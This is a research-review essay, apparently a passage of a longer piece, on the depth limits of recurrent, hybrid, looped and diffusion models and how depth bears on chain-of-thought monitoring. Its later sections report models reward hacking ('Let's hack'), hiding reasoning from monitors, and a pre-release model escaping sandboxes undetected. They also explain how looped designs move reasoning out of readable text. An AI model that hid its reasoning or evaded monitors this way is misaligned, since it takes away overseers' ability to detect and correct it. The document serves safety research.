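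*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a layer that groups the entries of its vector into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token. This has the same effect as multiplying by a complex number, which suits switches and clocks. Rotations of the same pair give the same result in any order, so their angles add up. The layer can therefore keep running totals of the angles and apply them when it writes to the state and reads from it, which takes little more computation than having no rotations.

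| Version (scores scaled so that guessing gives about 0 and perfection gives 100) | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 100 | 98.5 |
| Mamba-3 with rotations that ignore the token | 1.6 | 20.7 |
| Mamba-3 without rotations | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | 100 | 99.3 |

The property that makes these rotations easy to compute also limits them. Shakerinava and colleagues' theorem implies that Mamba-3 gains the ability to track switches and clocks, but not the ability to do tasks that need depth that grows with the input.

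DeltaNet and DeltaProduct can solve those tasks, but their state updates can still be combined in a tree. Merrill and colleagues note in *Olmo Hybrid* that DeltaNet can solve only problems in PNC1, a class slightly above NC1 and inside L. A fixed number of these layers can therefore track five balls, but cannot simulate Rule 110 unless P is much smaller than theorists believe.

### Recurrent layers in language models

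A running state has a fixed size, so it can't hold everything in a long text. Attention can look up any earlier token, but it has to keep all of them in memory. At 32,768 tokens, a standard attention layer of the Olmo 3 model would need 512 megabytes, compared with about one megabyte for a recurrent layer of Olmo Hybrid. Hybrid models therefore combine the two kinds of layer.

A small task shows what a model gains by combining recurrent layers with attention. The input is a long list of bits, five pointers to places in that list, and a series of swaps among the pointers. The model must output the bit that the first pointer points to after the swaps. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't track the swaps if TC0 and NC1 are different, and a recurrent network runs out of memory for the bits. A hybrid can track the swaps in its recurrent layers and then look up the bit with attention.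 In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, only the hybrid stayed accurate as the lists grew.

A hybrid of attention and recurrent layers, with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many filler tokens, can solve every problem in NC1. The proof uses Barrington's theorem directly. Attention turns the problem into a list of swaps among five objects, and the recurrent layers compute their combined effect.

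To test the idea at scale, Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid, a model with seven billion parameters, on up to six trillion tokens. Three of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, and the fourth uses attention. They compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size. The hybrid reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. When both models used the same method of adapting to long texts, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 on a test with texts of 64,000 tokens. A different adaptation method raised the hybrid's score to 85.0.

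The comparison is good evidence for hybrids, but it doesn't show that state tracking explains their advantage. Running a program in one's head is the most obvious everyday use of state tracking, yet after the main stage of training the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on code (17.1 against 19.6). After a further stage it scored slightly higher (32.9 against 32.1). Merrill and colleagues argue that a more expressive architecture should learn more efficiently even on tasks that don't need its extra abilities. In 2024, Grazzi and colleagues found a narrower benefit from negative eigenvalues, which improved DeltaNet's predictions on code and mathematics but left its scores on general language tests about the same. Several large hybrids, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, have recurrent layers of the same family without negative eigenvalues, so those layers can't make a swap in one update.

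Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) return to nonlinear updates in *M²RNN*. They argue that classical recurrent networks fell behind in language because their states were too small, not because their updates were nonlinear. A classical layer with *d* numbers in its state needs *d*² weights to update them, so doubling the state quadruples the weights. M²RNN uses a matrix as its state, as modern linear models do, but still applies a nonlinear function at every token.

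In a hybrid with seven billion parameters, M²RNN layers lowered perplexity by 0.4 to 0.5 points compared with Gated DeltaNet layers, although their states were only a third as large. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. M²RNN also tracked three balls perfectly on lists longer than those in training, but this is a weak test of its main advantage because constant depth is enough to track three balls. The layers are slow to train because they can't process a text in parallel, but replacing a single recurrent layer of an existing hybrid with an M²RNN layer brought similar gains and barely slowed training.

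### Guessing every state and correcting the guesses

Nonlinear updates don't merge into short descriptions, but guessing all the states and refining the guesses makes it possible to run them in parallel anyway. A method called DEER does this with Newton's method, the standard technique for solving nonlinear equations. If the true update is *h*ᵢ = *f*(*h*ᵢ₋₁), each repetition computes

new *h*ᵢ = *f*(old *h*ᵢ₋₁) + *J*ᵢ × (new *h*ᵢ₋₁ − old *h*ᵢ₋₁).

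The matrix *J*ᵢ describes how *f* responds to small changes near the old guess. The new states depend on each other only linearly, so a scan can compute all of them.

The number of repetitions needed depends on how errors spread. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (2025) measures this with the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ. The distance between two nearby states is multiplied by about e^λ at each step, so a system is predictable when λ is negative and chaotic when it is positive. In a family of recurrent networks that ranged from predictable to chaotic, the number of repetitions rose sharply where λ crossed zero. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* reports that other ways of improving the guess, including plain gradient descent, also slow down as λ rises.

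If each step halves an error, a mistake in one state shrinks to less than a thousandth of its size after ten steps. Distant parts of the sequence then hardly affect each other, so the method can correct them all at the same time. But if each step doubles an error, after twenty steps a mistake of one millionth has grown to about 1, and no late state can be right until the early ones are almost exactly right.

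In the same work, DEER was too slow to be useful on nine chaotic systems but fast on observers of those systems, which are programs that reconstruct a system's full state from partial measurements. The measurements keep correcting the estimate, so errors shrink even though the underlying system is chaotic.

A system can be chaotic in this sense without being inherently serial. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly doubles it and drops the whole part. Any error doubles at each step, so the system is chaotic. But the result of a thousand steps can be found by moving the number's binary digits a thousand places to the left and dropping the whole part, without computing the steps in between.

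The method can also be slow on an easy problem. Suppose a nonlinear network stores a light switch as one of two values and snaps back to the nearer one after every update. Small errors vanish, so *J*ᵢ is almost zero, and the formula reduces to flipping the old guess for the previous state. If the switch starts on, every update is a flip and the first guess is "on" throughout, the repetitions go as follows:

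| Repetition | After flip 1 | After flip 2 | After flip 3 | After flip 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | on | on | on | on |
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | on |
| 3 | off | on | off | off |
| 4 | off | on | off | on |

Each repetition guarantees only one more correct state, even though threshold gates could find the switch's position at constant depth by counting the flips. A small error disappears, but an error large enough to put the switch in the wrong position lasts forever. Predictability guarantees fast convergence only if large differences also fade, and a system that tracks a state exactly must preserve them.

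The method also has practical obstacles. With 1,000 numbers in the state, *J*ᵢ has a million entries for every token. ParaRNN, a 2025 version of the method for large language models, avoids this by making the matrices diagonal, which prevents the numbers in the state from mixing. Mishra and colleagues point out that this gives up much of what the nonlinear network could do. They add that nobody knows in advance how many repetitions a given architecture will need, and that running the updates in order may be faster.

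### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs a block of layers several times before it answers. Its depth is the number of layers in the block times the number of loops, plus any layers outside the block. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two layers at the start, a repeated block of four, and two at the end. With 32 loops, information passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores the weights of only eight. They varied the number of loops during training, so users can choose a different number when they run the model.

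With a fixed number of loops, the TC0 limit still applies. A model can exceed it only if longer inputs get more loops, and a number that grows with log *n* is enough to track five balls. Liu and colleagues list repeated layers among the methods that can solve inherently serial problems, but repeated layers can do so only if the number of loops grows faster than any fixed power of log *n*.

Another approach keeps the chain of thought but doesn't write it in words. In Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in late 2024, the top layer's vector at the last position becomes the input for the next position. This vector can carry far more information than a token, but people can't read it. The small model they tested did better with these hidden steps than with written ones on a logic task that required searching for a path, but worse on grade-school arithmetic.

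The following table compares these designs for 32 layers and an input of 80 tokens.

| Design | Longest chain, in layers |
|---|---|
| Transformer, one pass | 32 |
| The same transformer, with all its layers run four times | 128 |
| Ordinary stack of classical recurrent layers | 111 |
| Transformer with 80 hidden or written steps before the answer | 2,592 |

Training a model to reason in hidden steps brings back an old problem of recurrent networks, because the model must compute each hidden vector before it can compute the next. Training on written reasoning avoids this because the text already contains every step, so the model can process them all in parallel.

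### Why removing noise in steps adds little depth

Diffusion models also run one network many times. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image, video or text remains. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network has constant depth and the model meets certain conditions, the model can solve only problems in TC0, however many steps it takes. This limit holds even though a thousand steps through a 32-layer network apply 32,000 layers in sequence.

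Suppose the model has to produce a picture of the piece that stands on c4 after a list of moves. At each step, the network estimates the clean picture from the noisy one, and the best estimate is the average of all the pictures that are still possible. If the moves leave only one possible picture, that average is the correct picture, even when the input is pure noise. A network that estimates perfectly must therefore work out the answer in the first step, and the remaining steps add nothing.

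The proof covers imperfect networks by using a result of Gen Li and Yuling Yan. With *T* steps, the difference between the model's output distribution and the correct one is at most

*c* × (*d* (log *T*)³ / *T* + *ε* √(log *T*)),

where *c* is a constant, *d* is the dimension of the set of correct outputs and *ε* is the network's average error in estimating the noise. If *d* stays fixed and *ε* is small enough, some fixed *T* makes this less than one half for inputs of every length. A fixed number of runs through a constant-depth network still has constant depth.

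The model might be right only slightly more than half the time, so the proof runs many copies in parallel, each with different random noise, and takes a majority vote. For each input length, some choice of noise makes the vote right on every input. That choice may be hard to find, so the theorem places the problem in the version of TC0 in which a different circuit can be chosen freely for each length.

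The theorem has four main conditions:

- The network that removes the noise has constant depth.
- It estimates the noise accurately at every input length. A network trained for some other purpose could use the steps to carry out any computation.
- The dimension of the set of correct outputs doesn't grow with the input. A weaker version of the theorem lets it grow as a power of log *n*, and the number of steps and the depth then grow in the same way.
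- The answer always occupies the same positions, and reading it off takes a fixed amount of computation, so that no work is hidden there.

The condition on dimension matters most for language. A diffusion model that fills in a long block of intermediate working before its answer may have a set of correct outputs whose dimension grows with the problem, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't limit a model that writes one block after another and reads the finished blocks, because each new block can build on the last, as in a chain of thought.

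Liu and colleagues also cite experiments in which extra steps soon stopped helping. A diffusion language model predicted text about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024, and models that estimate distances in photographs improved little between 5 steps and 100. These results fit the theorem, but the experiments measured average quality on ordinary data. A more direct test would be to give a diffusion model long lists of swaps and check whether it can follow more of them with more steps.

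## What limited depth means for monitoring a model's reasoning

Anyone with access to a model's written chain of thought can read the intermediate results in it, but few people can make sense of those stored in hidden vectors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

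### From limited depth to readable reasoning

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that the limited depth of a pass forces some reasoning into the open. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, probably take planning.
2. Planning requires working memory, a place to keep intermediate results for later use.
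3. In a transformer, only written tokens can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, so a long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through the text.
4. Models learn from human writing and by default use words much as people do, so people can understand that text.

If all of this holds, a model that carries out a plan requiring a long chain of reasoning must write down some of that reasoning, and an automated monitor can flag what the model writes.

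The claim about transformers has the firmest support because it follows from how the layers connect, but it applies only to deep tasks. Small networks can rebuild the positions of human chess games almost perfectly in one pass, so a large model doesn't have to write down the positions of an ordinary game to follow it. Assuming NC ≠ P, a model would eventually have to write down intermediate steps to predict distant rows of Rule 110.

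Models also write out their reasoning when they don't have to. Korbak and colleagues report that models that exploit flaws in their training tasks often write phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Developers usually reward only the final answer, so the reasoning can contain intentions that the model has been trained to keep out of its replies. Korbak and colleagues don't know how much of monitoring's success comes from this habit and how much from models needing to write out their steps. The difference matters because further training could remove the habit but not a real need for written steps.

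The best evidence for the argument comes from tests of tasks that models can do only with written reasoning. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites experiments in which models struggled to do such tasks well while evading a monitor.

### Counting the operations between readable steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turn the claim about long chains into a number. They don't count layers, because researchers disagree about what a layer is. Instead they count simple operations. One gate can add or multiply two numbers, take the larger of them, or apply a function to a single number. For a network *f* with *S* parameters,

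Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of the longest path in *C*,

where *C* can be any circuit that computes *f* with a number of gates polynomial in *S*. The size limit rules out giant lookup tables.

People can read some points in a model's computation, such as the prompt and each written token. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any computation between one set of these points and the next. For an ordinary transformer, that is the depth of a single pass, even if the model writes thousands of tokens.

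The worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding four numbers in pairs takes two rounds.

| Part of the network | Multiplying | Adding | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

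The total is 9, but this is only an upper bound, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function, as one does here. With fixed weights, the output is a function of a single number, and the graph of this function consists of straight pieces. The definition allows any such function as one gate, so the network's true depth is 1.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the same method by hand to Google's Gemma 3 models. *T* is the number of tokens in the text.

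| Model | Upper bound | At the longest text the model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to 20 operations, because attention can sum its contributions in a tree.

These figures are upper limits and don't measure ability. The largest model has a limit of 11,662 gates, but it can't necessarily reason through that many steps before it writes a word. Many of those gates add up the products inside a matrix multiplication, and a single step of reasoning may take many layers. Even GPT-6 Astra manages only a handful of dependent steps on chains of obscure facts.

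Bounding a new design's depth by hand takes hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that does it in seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand because it misses some simplifications. The program gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of weights per token. The researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower, but part of the gap arises because the one they tested has only 28 layers, compared with Gemma's 48.

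### How the depth grows in other designs

The measure is more useful for comparing architectures than for judging a single model. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the size of the internal vectors, and *K* the number of hidden reasoning steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth, up to a constant | Effect of doubling a long text |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) | Rises slightly |
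| Recurrent layers | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | Almost doubles |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden vectors | *L* *K* (log *T* + log *D*) | Slightly more than doubles if *K* doubles too |

A model that saves internal vectors in permanent memory and reads them back in later conversations has no limit on its sequential depth, because each conversation can build on the last.

The formula for recurrent layers assumes that updates run one after another, so it overstates the depth of designs such as Mamba and DeltaNet, whose linear updates can be combined in a tree. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that published its own version of the measure in 2026, counts both designs as increasing depth moderately.

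The opaque depth of a diffusion model that writes text depends on what passes between its steps. If each step passes on only tokens that people can read, the opaque depth is that of one run of the network. Google's DiffusionGemma also passes on hidden vectors, so Redwood adds up the depth of all its steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that even readable intermediate text may explain less than a chain of thought, where the reasoning often appears in order.

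### What counts as a readable step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave users to decide which points are readable. Redwood's measure, called NLS depth, settles this with rules about how developers built the model:

- The model first learned to produce its intermediate tokens by imitating material that people can understand, including code and images.
- It has gained no new tokens without a human meaning.
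- Nobody has altered it to treat the tokens as a code for some other kind of data, such as its own internal vectors.
- Training doesn't adjust the weights by tracing errors backwards through the tokens, as it does through layers.

A gate in Redwood's circuits can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. Because the gates differ, Redwood's figures aren't directly comparable with those for Gemma above. For a standard transformer, Redwood gives the rule of thumb

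layers × (4⌈log₂ *D*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *T*⌉ + 17).

If a 32-layer model with vectors of 4,096 numbers reads an 80-ply game and then reasons for 80 steps, the text has 160 tokens, so one pass has a depth of about 32 × (48 + 8 + 17), or 2,336. If the model writes each step down, its NLS depth is also 2,336. If it passes hidden vectors from step to step instead, the 81 passes form one opaque chain with a depth of about 189,000, although the model does the same amount of sequential computation in both cases.

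Redwood found no open-source text-reasoning model with an NLS depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth in open-source models has grown little in recent years, because developers have added sequential computation mainly through longer written reasoning. Like written reasoning, text messages between copies of a model and notes saved as text don't increase NLS depth.

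The rules count a chain of thought as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish, because Redwood wanted a measure that companies could calculate before training begins. A low NLS depth therefore doesn't guarantee that people can follow the text. The measure can also overstate the concern. Redwood attributes the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in the definition, which gives full weight to a long sequence of operations that accounts for very little of the model's computation.

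Looped transformers need particular care because running the whole network *k* times per token can increase the depth by more than a factor of *k*. Attention stores results at each position for later tokens to read, and Geiping and colleagues describe a way to save memory by letting different loops share the same storage. With ten loops and five storage slots, the sixth loop overwrites what the first loop stored, so the first loop of the next token reads a result from the sixth loop of the previous one.

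Results can therefore pass from late computation back to early computation without going through the text, so the third step of Korbak and colleagues' argument fails. Each token can add about five loops to the chain, so 80 tokens allow a chain of roughly 400 loops, even though no token gets more than ten. Depth grows with the length of the text, so a limit on loops per token does not bound it.

### What a limit on depth doesn't guarantee

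Even in an ordinary transformer, the argument shows only that some of the reasoning must pass through the text. For example, the chess model that writes one letter for each moving piece may need those letters to follow a long game, and people can read them. But if the model decides in its final pass that White is better, the letters don't include its reasons. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the written part of a model's reasoning may look harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the network.

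*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate a text's legibility, which is whether a reader can follow it, and its coverage, which is whether it includes the reasoning one would expect. The piece letters are legible, but they leave out the reasoning behind the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard such ratings as a basic check that can't certify a text as interpretable.

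A more direct test is whether a monitor reaches the right conclusion. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, scores a monitor by multiplying how often it detects a property that is present by how often it correctly clears cases where the property is absent. A monitor that detects 90% of the cases with the property and clears 80% of those without it scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, which fits the argument from depth, but longer texts also give a monitor more evidence.

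The premise about planning is also open to doubt. An agent with permission to delete records can do damage with one command. Korbak and colleagues say it is an open question whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning. They expect more dangerous actions to become possible without it as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work.

No one knows how much depth a harmful plan would need. The figures for Gemma put an upper limit on what a network could compute in one pass, but they can't show that a given plan exceeds that limit. Models can also improve without getting deeper, by using their layers better. One-pass ability rose sharply with Astra, and as it grows, fewer tasks will require written steps.

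### Findings on the newest models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, even when instructed to. Larger models had more control, and models had less when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI took the models' poor control as a good sign for monitoring.

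By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. It found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this kind of control. It calls such control and the ability to reason without written steps imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draws attention to the link between better text prediction and unwritten reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish data on it, as OpenAI has done. Predicting text well is the main goal of basic training. If the connection holds, monitorability can decline without any developer setting out to hide a model's reasoning.

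The UK institute had warned of such a decline in May in *Loss of Oversight*, in which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models do this in normal use.

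The institute also tested a monitor that had access only to a model's actions. In the least protected of its simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what a model can do), 45% of the attempts Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out got past the restrictions without raising an alarm. For earlier models the figure was below 15%. The test used a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor detected nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions. The monitor didn't read any reasoning, so the experiment doesn't test the argument from depth, but it shows that monitoring actions alone is an imperfect substitute for reading the chain of thought.

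Redwood notes, citing the system card (the safety report released with the model), that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI explains that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and says this wasn't intentional. OpenAI disputes a press report that a new technique improved Astra's performance and may have made its thinking less transparent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring models' thoughts to keep getting harder.

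The cause isn't public. Redwood thinks the evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor, while *astra is hard to monitor* attributes part of the change to greater ability and the rest to several possible causes, none confirmed. Pachocki said the depth of OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but that doesn't rule out an important change, because, as Redwood points out, doubling the depth by looping would equal years of growth in ordinary models. The quoted statement also leaves unclear whether he meant depth for each token or across a whole reply. The difference would matter if loops shared stored attention results, though no public evidence shows that Astra's do.

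OpenAI still relies on reading Astra's reasoning. *astra is hard to monitor* notes that key evidence in the system card for the model's good behaviour comes from this monitoring, so reasoning that is harder to monitor also weakens that evidence.

In 2025, Korbak, Pachocki and colleagues asked developers to publish measurements of monitorability and consider them when choosing an architecture. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the European Union's code of practice, developers file this information with the EU's AI Office. Redwood wants companies to disclose NLS depth as well. If Astra's depth were well above that of earlier models, architecture would be a plausible cause of the decline in monitorability, but if it were similar, training or better use of the same depth would be more likely.
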